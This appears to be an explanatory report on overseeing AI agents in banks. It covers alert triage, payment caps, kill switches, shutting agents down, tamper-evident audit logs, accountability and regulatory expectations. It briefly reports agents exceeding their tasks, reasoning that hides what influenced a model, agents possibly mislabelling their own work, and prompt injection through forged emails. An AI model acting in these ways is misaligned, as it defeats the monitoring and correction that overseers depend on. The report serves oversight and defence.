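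A better detection rate barely helps, because catching all ten harmful actions adds one true alert and leaves the thousand false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% still leaves about 100 false alerts, so roughly one alert in 12 is real. Any detector that checks actions one at a time will have this problem because harmful actions are rare.

Security teams often group alerts. Elastic's *Entra ID Protection Risk Detection* describes a rule that collects single warnings from Microsoft's product as a "building block" for later investigation, not as separate alerts. Another rule, listed on detection.fyi, fires only when one user has more than two warnings in a short time.

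Suppose the million actions are divided into 50,000 tasks of 20 actions each, and the ten harmful actions fall into two tasks, five in each. The bank now opens a case only if a task has at least two warnings. If false warnings occur independently, a harmless task has about a 0.019% chance of two or more, which gives about nine false cases a day. The two harmful tasks will almost certainly each have at least two warnings, so analysts get about 11 cases, two of them real.

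The real number of false cases would be higher because warnings are not always independent. When an agent gets an unfamiliar but legitimate task, many of its actions may look odd together. Grouping warnings can also hide the worst actions. If the ten harmful actions were changes to account numbers, each in a separate task, each would usually produce only one warning, and the bank would miss nearly all of them.

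Ranking actions by consequence helps with this problem. Suppose that 20,000 of the million actions can move money, change a payee's details or alter permissions, and that all ten harmful actions are among them. If analysts investigate every alert about these actions, they will find nine real alerts and about 20 false ones. Nearly a third of the alerts are real, and analysts can investigate them all in less than five hours.

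| What analysts investigate | True | False | What gets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every warning | 9 actions | About 1,000 | One harmful action, and more if analysts stop reading |
| Tasks with at least two warnings | 2 tasks | About 9 | Harm done in a single action |
| Warnings about consequential actions | 9 actions | About 20 | Harm from actions the bank ranked as minor |

The ranking depends on the bank's guess about which actions can do harm. Reading one customer's record seems minor, but reading 3,000 doesn't. A bank can combine the two methods by investigating each warning about a consequential action individually and grouping the rest.

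### How much money can leave first

An alert is useful only if the agent stops soon afterwards. Suppose that the British bank's invoice-paying agent starts making wrong payments of £2,000 each, 20 a minute, and that five minutes pass before the bank cuts it off:

20 × £2,000 × 5 = £200,000

With the £50,000 daily cap from the earlier example, and nothing yet paid that day, the ledger rejects every payment after the 25th. The agent reaches that point in 75 seconds, and the bank loses at most £50,000. The bank's exposure is the smaller of the cap and the amount the agent can pay out before it stops.

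Stopping the agent after two minutes instead of five would save nothing here, because the cap already limits the loss to less than the £80,000 that would leave in two minutes without it. The kill switch reduces this loss only if the bank notices the fault and stops the agent within 75 seconds, which probably rules out waiting for a person.

A daily payment cap does not limit the total loss from a failure that continues for many days. The cap resets each day, so an unnoticed fault could cost the bank another £50,000 the next day. A fraudster who diverts one £2,000 payment a day would stay far below the cap but would have £120,000 after 60 days. The bank therefore needs monitoring to limit how many days the losses continue. A payment cap also does not limit how much data is copied, so the bank needs a separate limit on how many records an agent can read.

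### Who may stop the agent

Detecting a risky agent doesn't stop it, so a bank also needs a way to block it. Microsoft calls its risk detection and blocking policies "operationally inseparable" because the policies rely on detection to identify what to block.

However, automatic blocking also acts on false alarms. Microsoft says in its guidance that blocking leaves legitimate agents unaffected, but its product lets users mark a flagged agent as a false positive. If a bank disabled an agent after each of 1,000 false alerts a day, its agents would get very little work done.

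A bank can base its response on the strength of the evidence that an agent is misbehaving. If the agent takes a single odd action, the bank might only refer that action to a person. After several related warnings, it might restrict the agent to read-only access. The bank could disable the agent automatically if the agent breaks a fixed rule, for example by trying to use a payments officer's login, and otherwise let an analyst decide whether to disable it.

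Someone also needs the authority to make that decision at any hour. Supervisors have been asking lenders about kill switches and who has authority to intervene, three sources told The Daily Record (2026). About a third of US bankers in a 2026 survey named kill-switch protocols as the area of AI risk where their bank was least prepared, according to American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. For an agent like the one that repairs payments, any analyst on duty should be able to stop it without asking permission, because a mistaken stop causes only a few hours' delay. Restarting it should require approval from both the agent owner and the security team.

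### Shutting an agent down

A program that has credentials, open connections and unfinished work doesn't have a single off switch. The bank has to take several steps, and the first two should happen together:

1. Revoke the agent's tokens. The bank disables the agent's identity so that it can't get new tokens, and cancels those it has, including refresh tokens. Elastic's *Entra ID Protection* similarly advises revoking tokens after a user's account shows signs of compromise.
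2. Cut its connections. The gateway, the credential broker and the software that connects to the payment rail all refuse the agent's requests.
3. Find the processes it started, such as scheduled jobs, scripts and tasks that it gave to other agents, and stop those too.
4. Preserve the records, including the agent's logs, instructions and stored memory, before anyone deletes or restarts anything.
5. Move urgent work to a backup process.
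6. Reverse what the bank can still reverse.

Cancelling an agent's access token isn't enough to stop it immediately, because some systems accept a cancelled token until it expires. An agent making 20 payments a minute could make up to 200 more before a ten-minute token expires, so cutting its connection to the payment rail matters more than cancelling the token. If the agent used an employee's login, the bank has to disable that as well.

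Finding the agent's processes is easier if each one carries the agent's identity from the start. Otherwise, staff have to trace which program launched which. *Detecting Shadow AI* also looks for evidence that remains after a program has ended, such as its configuration and installation files. This would help staff find a job that isn't running now but will start at midnight.

Ending a program can destroy evidence by erasing what it held in memory. If the bank has already cut the program's connections, it can often pause the program and copy its memory before ending it. MAS expects incident plans to cover protecting evidence, isolating the threat and safely restoring the service.

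When a vendor runs the agent, as FIS does with its money-laundering investigator, the bank can cut off the agent's access to the bank's records but can't search the vendor's systems for processes or copy the agent's memory. It needs the vendor's help for that, and the two should agree on the arrangements before there is an incident. Under MAS's new AI guidelines, which start to take effect in October 2027, institutions should consider contingency plans for unexpected behaviour before they use a third party's AI, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. An institution that can't reduce the risks to an acceptable level should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

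#### Moving the work

A bank that can't manage without an agent will hesitate to stop it. The Reuters source who described backup tests mentioned loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. Some of these functions tolerate a stop much better than others. A loan application can wait until tomorrow, but if a fraud-detection agent stops, payments continue without that check, and the bank has to hold the riskier ones or lower its limits until a replacement is working.

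The backup shouldn't be another copy of the same agent, which may have the same fault. The bank may not have enough clerks to take over all the agent's work. If an agent can do 960 address checks in a working day and a clerk needs five minutes for each, the checks would take 80 hours, so the bank would need ten clerks at short notice. A more realistic plan is to let fixed rules handle the simplest cases, assign two or three clerks to the urgent ones and let the rest wait.

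Those clerks need regular practice, because people forget how to do work that software has taken over. MAS asks institutions to test their recovery plans regularly and warns that untested measures can make an incident worse. A useful test would be to switch off the payment-repair agent on an ordinary working day and count how many payments are late by the next day.

#### Reversing the damage

In the supplier example, staff should first withdraw the agent's proposals from the release queue, because this is easy and an officer might release one at any moment. They should then contact the receiving banks about payments that have already gone out, because the money becomes harder to recover as the fraudster moves it on.

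Restoring changed records can wait a little longer but needs more care. The bank should restore only the values that the agent changed, because returning every account number to its value from last week would also undo corrections that staff have made since. The bank can't make information secret again once the agent has sent it outside, so it has to work out whose information it was and whom to tell.

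Before restarting the agent, the bank has to find out what went wrong. If the forged email is still in the supplier mailbox, a fresh copy of the agent with new credentials may read it and make the same change.

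## What must be recorded so that an agent's action can be reconstructed?

Suppose the cleaning company says, six months after the €18,400 payment was repaired, that the money never arrived. The clerk has forgotten the case, and the bank has replaced the model inside the agent. The investigator has to rely on the audit log, which should show what the agent proposed, what the checks decided, who approved the payment and what happened next.

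### The record of one repaired payment

The investigator needs to know which agent and model version acted, for whom, under which permission, on what information, with whose approval and with what result. An invented record could answer these questions as follows, assuming that the company really had changed banks:

| Question | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Which case? | Returned payment RP-2291, €18,400 to the cleaning company | Returned-payments system |
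| Which agent? | Payment-repair agent, with the versions of its model, instructions and tools | Software that runs the agent |
| For whom? | The payments clerk, who assigned the case at 10:00 | Token service |
| Under which permission? | Token number, scope and expiry at 10:10 | Token service |
| On what information? | Return notice, register entry, two invoices, one email and the account-name check, each with a digest of its content | Gateway |
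| What did it propose? | Account ending 8820 instead of 4471, with the same payee and amount | Gateway |
| What did the check decide? | Escalate under version 12 of the rules, because the new number appears only in the email | Runtime check |
| Who approved it? | The payments officer, at 10:52, after calling the company | Release system |
| With what result? | Payment sent at 10:53, with the payment rail's reference and confirmation | Software that connects to the rail |

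The exact account numbers matter because an investigator couldn't tell where the money went from an entry that said only "amendment proposed". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds this gap in a draft internet standard for agent authorisation. The standard's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient.

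### Why ordinary logs fall short

Banks already log a lot, but mostly to find technical faults. Programs that share a service account look the same in these logs, which are scattered across systems. The mailbox log shows that someone opened a message and the payment system's log shows that a number changed, but nothing links the two entries. An IETF draft on auditing agents similarly says that existing tools often capture isolated events and don't consistently show who delegated what.

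*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes this problem in a working system whose agents checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The logs of the agents' tool calls were good enough for debugging, but an auditor starting from an applicant's case couldn't reliably find the calls behind the decision. The team then added the case number to every tool call, and internal auditors could reconstruct the whole chain from that number alone. This meant changing and retesting every existing tool, so a bank would do better to require a case number before it builds its tools.

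The same deployment shows why the record needs to include which version of the rules the agents applied. The lender's compliance staff had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the new policy was still awaiting approval for the agents' document store, so the agents kept applying the old one. Internal auditors noticed the problem, which the system's own monitoring had not detected.

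Ordinary logs also rarely show how a step began. "Account number changed by clerk" could mean that the clerk typed the number, accepted an AI suggestion or left an agent running under their login. Each step therefore needs a label showing whether AI suggested it, a person started it or it ran automatically. In the example, the clerk started the repair, AI suggested the amendment, the escalation was automatic and the officer released the payment. The receiving system should set the label, because an agent could mislabel its own work. If a clerk can copy an AI suggestion into a form by hand, the form should also record which suggestion the clerk copied.

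The timing of entries also matters. In the design by Guda and colleagues, the system writes one entry before a tool runs and another when it finishes, so a crash in between leaves the first entry without a second. The system also numbers the entries in each case, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence.

### When attribution has legal consequences

Institutions must be able to explain some of their decisions. A US lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, and Regulation B requires these to accurately describe the factors it actually considered. Guda and colleagues argue that this makes agent identity a problem of attribution "with statutory consequences". If one agent fetches a credit file, another assesses it and a third assembles the decision, the lender may know the result without knowing which factor produced it. Guda and colleagues therefore recommend recording the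 messages between agents as well as the calls to the model.

If a prompt injection changes a credit decision, the lender may also send the applicant a letter with the wrong reasons. That letter may break the rule even if the attack did no other harm.

The paper's evidence comes from one deployment, whose records are confidential, and it concerns credit applicants. Repairing a supplier payment isn't a credit decision, so this duty doesn't apply to it. The case for recording causes still applies, because a bank that can't explain why €18,400 went to a particular account will struggle to show whether the clerk, the officer or the software was at fault. Guda and colleagues note, however, that a fully reconstructable case may still contain a wrong decision.

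### How a log reveals later changes

An employee who made a mistake, or an attacker with enough access, may want to edit the log. NIST asked in its concept paper how agents could log their actions in a "tamper-proof" way. In practice, banks usually use a tamper-evident log, which makes changes detectable but can't prevent them.

Such a log uses a hash function to calculate a digest, or hash, of each entry, like the digest that ties an officer's approval to an exact payment. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the entries form a chain. The method began with Haber and Stornetta's scheme for time-stamping documents, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), and a version of it now protects public logs of website certificates.

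Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, uses a chain of this kind for decisions about agents' tool calls. Its formula amounts to:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, i is the entry's number, eᵢ is its content, and ‖ joins the pieces together. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, h₀.

Suppose the payments officer approved the cleaning company's new account without calling anyone, and later wants to hide that the check required a review. The officer persuades a database administrator to change entry 2 from "escalate" to "auto-execute". The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

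| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes account ending 8820 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Check decides: escalate | b93a | e06f |
| 3 | Officer approves account ending 8820 | 41d7 | 9a25 |

If the administrator changes only the text, entry 2 no longer matches its stored hash. A more careful administrator would also recalculate the hashes of entries 2 and 3, which makes the chain consistent again but changes its final hash from 41d7 to 9a25. If the bank stored 41d7 somewhere that neither the agent nor the administrator can write to, the two values won't match and an auditor will know that somebody changed the log.

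Detecting tampering therefore depends largely on the outside copy. Chaining alone can't stop an attacker from deleting the whole log or replacing it with a new chain, as *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on securing robots, points out. The paper suggests that high-risk systems store the latest hash elsewhere after every privileged action. If a bank did so only once an hour, and its agent made 20 payments a minute, an attacker could rewrite the records of up to 1,200 payments before the next copy.

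Who holds the copy depends on whom the bank needs to convince. A separate team inside the bank may be enough for an internal investigation. But a customer or a court may suspect the bank itself, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log run entirely by the operator still requires trust in the operator. In that case, an outside time-stamping service can hold the hash without seeing any payment details.

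### Why an unaltered log may still be wrong

The chain shows whether entries have changed since the outside copy. It can't show that the entries were true when the system wrote them, or that the system left none out. If the agent's software records a phone call that nobody made, the chain will preserve the false entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, excludes completeness from its goals.

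This is a practical weakness because an agent's record usually has only one source. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the software driving the agent wrote the record. It also tested how well AI models and a human panel could read such records. Some readers could identify what went wrong in up to nine out of ten runs, but even the best noticed only half of the alterations made for the test.

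A second log, written independently of the software, makes a large difference. Zhao reports a small test from the same research in which a hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The hash chain missed the omissions because a missing entry leaves it nothing to check.

A bank already has a good second record of payments in the payment rail's statement. It should check that every payment on the statement has a log entry and that every logged payment appears on the statement. The statement doesn't cover what the agent read, so the bank also needs a gateway log for that.

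Zhao uses an invented case of an agent that sends emails to show how to interpret discrepancies between records. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three outgoing emails, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Elsewhere in the case, the agent's chat window records a user's confirmation of an email, but the authorisation server has no approval on file. Zhao counts that email as a violation of the firm's policy, which requires an approval from the server.

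Disproving a claim about an agent takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose a bank says that an officer approved every new account number in March. One payment to a new number without an approval disproves this, provided the approval log is complete. To support the claim, the bank has to account for every payment to a new number. If it lost an hour of the approval log, it can't show whether the numbers were approved for payments that depend on that hour, and the investigator should say so instead of presuming a violation.

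### The agent's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and a bank can log it when the vendor makes it available. For the cleaning company, the log might contain "The invoice and the email agree, so I will use the new number." The model generated this explanation just as it generates other text, and it may omit factors that influenced the change, so an investigator who treats it as the reason could be wrong.

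Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the questions were much simpler than most office work.

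METR reached a more favourable result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When the hints were so complex that a model had to work through them in writing, its reasoning almost always showed that it had used them. Written reasoning is therefore probably better evidence of how an agent conducted a long money-laundering investigation than of how it chose between two account numbers, which it can do without writing much down.

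In 2026, AISI found invalid grounds in Mythos 5's reasoning, which is a further reason for caution. But in the July 2026 incident, the reasoning of OpenAI's agents did show that they knew they were exceeding their tasks. An investigator can reasonably give more weight to such an admission than to an innocent explanation, though neither is proof.

The bank can test the agent's explanation by running the case again. If the agent says it relied on the invoice, staff can give a copy of the agent the same material without the email, and repeat this perhaps 20 times because a model's answers vary. If the copy almost never proposes the new account number, the email probably mattered. The bank needs the original inputs, instructions and model version to run this test, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version by then.

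Guda and colleagues suggest another check that doesn't rely on the agent's explanation. It compares the factors in the record with those the applicable policy requires and flags any difference. They acknowledge that this check misses an injection whose result fits the policy. It would also miss a forged email that satisfies the bank's rules for changing an account number.

### What brokers and banks must keep

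Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires US brokers to keep communications they send and receive, including internal memoranda, that relate to their "business as such". Brokers must keep these for three years and investment advisers must keep theirs for five, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*.

Neither the SEC nor FINRA has settled whether prompts and outputs count as communications. *AI Prompts and Responses*, by Diamond and Sheridan, gives arguments for both views. A prompt may be a command to software, like an instruction to a spreadsheet, and a prompt about drafting a compliance policy may not concern the business "as such". But prompts often go to an outside company whose staff may see them, and FINRA already holds firms responsible for AI-generated messages to the public. Keeping prompts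 would also serve the rule's purpose, because staff could otherwise hide how they reached a decision.

The "as such" argument has looked weaker since February 2026, when the broker Arete failed to persuade a federal court with a version of it. Arete had argued that it didn't have to keep certain text messages, including some about compliance.

That debate is mostly about employees who use chatbots. An agent's email to a customer is plainly a communication, but its query to a supplier register looks more like a software command. The law firm Snell & Wilmer nevertheless advises brokers to treat logs of intermediate tool calls and data retrieval as Rule 17a-4 records (*FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, 2025). Archive Intel, a vendor, objects that much of the commentary extending the rules to prompts is based on a single FINRA sentence about practices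 that firms "may want to consider".

The objection seems legally right, but a broker whose agent changes records should keep these logs anyway, because it can't investigate an error without them. The legal question then mainly affects how long the broker keeps the logs and in what form. Rule 17a-4 lets brokers store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system that tracks changes and can recreate the original. A hash chain alone doesn't satisfy the second option, because it reveals a change but can't restore the original.

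Different laws require banks to keep different records. New York's cybersecurity regulation requires the financial firms it covers to keep for five years the records needed to reconstruct material financial transactions, which could well include a payment changed by an agent. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. From 2 December 2027, this will apply to systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but an agent that repairs supplier payments probably isn't high-risk.

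### Full logs and data privacy

A log of everything an agent reads puts information from several protected systems in one place. Even the cleaning company's case includes a clerk's name, bank details and private correspondence, and a money-laundering investigation contains far more personal data. European data protection law requires institutions to limit the personal data they keep. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, though not while another law requires the institution to keep it.

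Erasing an entry would normally break the hash chain. Kodathala avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content and calculating the chain from digests of it. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content but keeps the row. The chain still verifies, so an auditor can see what the system decided but can no longer read the underlying message. *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts content and lets its holder disclose one event without revealing the rest.

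A digest can itself leak information. An eight-digit British account number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the one that matches. The bank should add a long random number to the content before hashing it and erase that number along with the content.

Logging less personal data is better still. In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, software extracted only the fields needed for the identity check and removed personal details or replaced them with placeholders before anything reached the model. The list linking placeholders to people stayed inside the lender's controlled environment. But staff had to handle any case that depended on other information.

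The payment-repair agent's log could likewise store the email's reference and digest instead of a second copy. But if the mailbox deletes messages after 90 days, an investigator six months later will have the digest but not the email. The mailbox therefore has to keep any message an agent relied on until the log entry that refers to it is deleted.

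## Who answers for an institution's agent, and what do supervisors expect?

An audit log can show what happened to a payment without settling who should have prevented a mistake. Suppose a fraudster did write the email in the cleaning company's name. The payment-repair agent proposed the fraudster's account number, and the runtime check referred the case to the payments officer, who released the payment without calling the company. The €18,400 is gone, and the bank still owes it to the cleaning company.

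The bank bears this loss because the money was its own, while other rules apply to customers' money. The bank still has to work out who internally should explain the payment, fix the cause and accept any penalty.

### One wrong payment, traced through the bank

Many banks divide risk management into three "lines of defence". The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, applies this structure to AI in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The business unit that uses an agent assesses the agent's risks and controls. A separate risk function reviews that assessment, and internal audit checks whether the controls work. Risk and audit staff have to be independent of the team that built the agent so that they don't review their own work.

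For the lost €18,400, responsibility could fall as follows:

| Who | What they controlled | What would put them at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Payments clerk | Assigning the case to the agent | Knowing that the email was suspicious and saying nothing |
| Payments officer | Releasing the payment | Skipping a required call that there was time to make |
| Agent owner, the head of supplier payments | The agent's purpose and permissions, and the officer's workload | Ignoring earlier cases in which the agent trusted a forged email |
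| Technology team | The runtime check and the release screen | A bug that filled in the agent's account number before the officer had called |
| Risk function | The review of the agent before launch | Accepting the agent without asking how it handled forged emails |
| Internal audit | Tests of whether the controls work | Reporting that officers call suppliers without checking any calls |
| Vendor | The model and its updates | Replacing the model without the notice that the contract requires |
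| Senior management | Staffing, budget and the amount of risk the bank accepts | Cutting the release team after hearing that officers were skipping calls |

More than one of them may be at fault. For example, the officer could have skipped the call on a day when the release screen was also broken, and neither failure would excuse the other.

The audit log mainly helps an investigator judge the clerk and the officer. To judge the others, the investigator needs to know who approved the launch, what the risk function objected to and who decided how many officers to employ. The FSB suggests recording who is responsible at each stage of an AI system's life, along with the system's approved uses and any problems not yet fixed. According to the same draft, some large banks keep this information in dedicated software, while some banks that use less AI keep it in spreadsheets.

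Reusing an agent makes it harder to decide who answers for it. If the invoice reader serves both the payments team and the auditors, it has one owner but two groups of users. Some banks deal with this by certifying an agent only for defined uses. The team that certified the invoice reader for printed invoices would then answer if it misread one. But if the payments team gave it handwritten notes, which it was not certified to read, the payments team would answer for the result.

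### Why the agent can't answer for the payment

Disabling or retraining an agent may prevent another loss, but it holds nobody to account, because the agent has nothing to lose. Blaming the agent would also let the people who control it avoid responsibility, though they decided that it would read an open mailbox and that one officer would check its work. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which was in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that a bank has allowed to change payments.

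In its June draft, the FSB suggested adapting human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It dropped the idea from its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB instead says institutions should recognise that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It also says an agent's behaviour can change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

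Employee-style controls can still be useful after the change. But a manager who calls an agent an employee may start to share responsibility with it, as managers do with experienced staff, and this is the most harmful effect of the comparison.

### When the nearest employee takes the blame

The payments officer is the easiest person to blame, because the log has the officer's name beside the release. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The title compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

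Whether this would be unfair to the officer depends on the conditions the officer works under. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework for its examiners. Under the framework, when a use of AI has serious consequences, examiners should consider whether the people overseeing the system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

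The payments officer needs information, authority and practical ability. If the release screen doesn't show that the new account number came only from an email, the officer lacks information. An officer who needs a manager's permission to delay a payment lacks authority, at least when the manager is away. Practical ability depends mostly on time. If a call to a supplier takes ten minutes, one officer can make 48 calls in an eight-hour day. If the agent sends 60 new account numbers a day and the bank expects the officer to clear them all, the officer has to release at least 12 without a call. If one of those 12 is fraudulent, the head of supplier payments is more to blame than the officer who released it.

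A bank can look for this problem before it loses money. The FSB suggests investigating when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. An officer who approves every payment may be working with a very accurate agent, so the bank should also check how long each approval took and whether the officer made the call. These figures need to reach someone with the power to hire another officer or slow the agent down. Managers who have known for months that approvals take 20 seconds can't plausibly claim to be surprised that the officer didn't call.

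The worry about unfair blame can also go too far. If the officer had only three cases that morning, a clear procedure and the company's phone number, skipping the call was the officer's own mistake. Excusing it because AI was involved would weaken the deterrence that makes a human approver useful.

The opposite risk is that so many people share responsibility for an agent that nobody feels responsible. For example, a committee might approve the launch and a risk team might sign a form, each assuming that the other examined the forged-email problem. Naming an owner for the agent helps only if that person can change its permissions, reduce its workload and stop it. Otherwise, the bank has only shifted the blame for failures from the officer to the officer's manager, who also has too little control over the agent to prevent them.

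Before launch, the bank should therefore write down what the officer must check, how many cases the officer can check this way in a day, and who decides what happens to the rest. The officer should be able to hold a payment without having to justify the delay to the person whose targets it affects.

### What the vendor answers for

A bank that buys its agent, or the model inside it, can recover some losses from the vendor, but it can't transfer its regulatory duties to the vendor. In October 2026, MAS told institutions that they "remain accountable for AI used in the services they deliver", according to The Straits Times. US regulators took the same position on third parties in general in their 2023 joint guidance.

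Suppose a contract requires 30 days' notice before the vendor changes the model. The vendor changes it without notice, and the new model accepts a supplier's email as confirmation of an account number, so the cleaning company's payment goes to the fraudster. The vendor has broken the contract and may owe the bank damages. But the bank still has to pay the cleaning company and explain to its supervisor why one unannounced change was enough to cause a loss. If the officer would have caught the forgery by calling, the vendor will probably also argue that the bank caused its own loss.

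The contract determines much of what the bank can find out and what losses it can recover. The FSB's draft recommends terms that let a bank monitor the service, audit the vendor and get the information it needs, plus terms on data, business continuity and ending the contract. If only the vendor can return an agent to its earlier version, the contract should require the vendor to tell the bank promptly about changes. Warranties (promises to meet certain standards) and indemnities (promises to cover certain losses) can partly make up for what the vendor won't disclose.

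A small bank may have trouble getting such terms from a large AI company. One option in the draft is a pooled audit, in which several institutions share the cost of examining one vendor. Banks can also use the technical summaries that AI developers publish about their models, but the FSB points out that these may not explain how to connect a model safely to a bank's systems. A summary might report how well a model resists prompt injection in general, but not whether a bank should let the model read a supplier mailbox.

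When a vendor can't or won't provide enough assurance, the FSB recommends other controls, such as more testing before launch, stricter approval of certain actions or limiting the product to low-risk work. MAS expects much the same, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (*金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*). For example, a bank could let a poorly documented agent collect invoices but not propose account numbers.

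### United States: from an exclusion to a framework for examiners

For most of 2026, US supervisors had no written guidance specifically for banks' AI agents. On 17 April, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a good one. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

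The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, which excludes software that only follows fixed rules. So it covers a conventional credit-scoring model, but not the payment-repair agent or a simple script that sends payments. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They also said they will issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

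American Banker's opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports removing the old framework, which suited large language models badly and slowed their adoption, but criticises the agencies for not replacing it. Examiners can still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents, because banks have a general duty to operate safely and soundly, but the agencies have not told banks what would satisfy an examiner.

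The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, its framework for examiners. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, in line with the September executive order, but covers ordinary uses such as payments and customer service, not just unusually capable systems. It is aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI.

The OCC groups 16 topics under six pillars. Applied to the payment-repair agent, they might lead an examiner to ask the following questions:

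| Pillar | Possible question about the agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Has the bank approved it to change anything besides the account number? |
| Risk | How much could a wrong number cost, and could the bank get the money back? |
| Control | What prevents it from releasing a payment or editing the supplier register? |
| Oversight | Who watches it, and who is accountable for its use? |
| Resilience | Could the bank stop it and still pay its suppliers? |
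| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work after a model update? |

Under the framework's main principle, controls should depend more on the possible consequences of a failure than on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The April guidance defines its scope by technique and excludes both systems, so it would not have captured this difference.

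The framework illustrates the principle with four risk tiers. According to *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances, while Tier 4, the lowest, covers systems under human control that expose no customer or financial data. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the factors that examiners may consider, including whether the bank can reverse an action, how much the system may do by itself, how sensitive its data is, whether staff can trace its outputs and whether it relies on a third party.

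The earlier invoice-paying agent, which sends up to £10,000 without approval, would sit near Tier 1 at an American bank. The payment-repair agent is harder to place. It changes one field and an officer releases the payment, which suggests lower risk, but it also reads confidential records and can contribute to an irreversible loss. If the officer approves everything without looking, the agent has more autonomy than the approval step suggests. The OCC gives no formula for weighing these factors and assigns no fixed controls to each tier, so two examiners could reasonably disagree about the same agent.

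A single test before launch may also not be enough. Steptoe notes that the framework recognises this problem for systems whose answers vary or whose behaviour changes with new prompts, model updates or a vendor's modifications. A bank whose system passed its test may therefore need to show what it has done since.

None of this creates a new requirement. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and it doesn't want examiners to treat AI as a separate category of risk. But a bank would be unwise to ignore the framework, because its examiner may use it at the next inspection. Greenberg Traurig advises banks to consider the framework when they design their controls, and expects examiners to look more closely at payment agents, instant credit decisions and systems that release payments held for suspected fraud.

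The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and states that a person reviewed, edited and approved it. This is the usual arrangement for a drafting tool, and the agency remains responsible for the text.

#### Brokers and other banks

The OCC's framework doesn't apply to brokers. FINRA's oversight report of December 2025 lists the main risks it sees in their agents:

- acting without human approval
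- exceeding the authority that the user intended
- taking many steps that are hard to trace or explain
- storing, revealing or misusing sensitive data
- lacking the specialist knowledge a task requires
- pursuing a badly designed goal in ways that harm investors, the firm or markets

The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing supervision rule is binding. That rule requires a broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, and FINRA applies its rules regardless of the technology a broker uses. A broker whose agent sends customers misleading messages can't defend itself by pointing out that no rule mentions agents.

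The Daily Record reported in October 2026 that supervisors were asking about kill switches and authority. Those questions came before the OCC's framework. A bank could fail to answer the question about authority even if its technology works well. For example, an analyst may have a button that stops the payment-repair agent but worry about getting into trouble for delaying payments.

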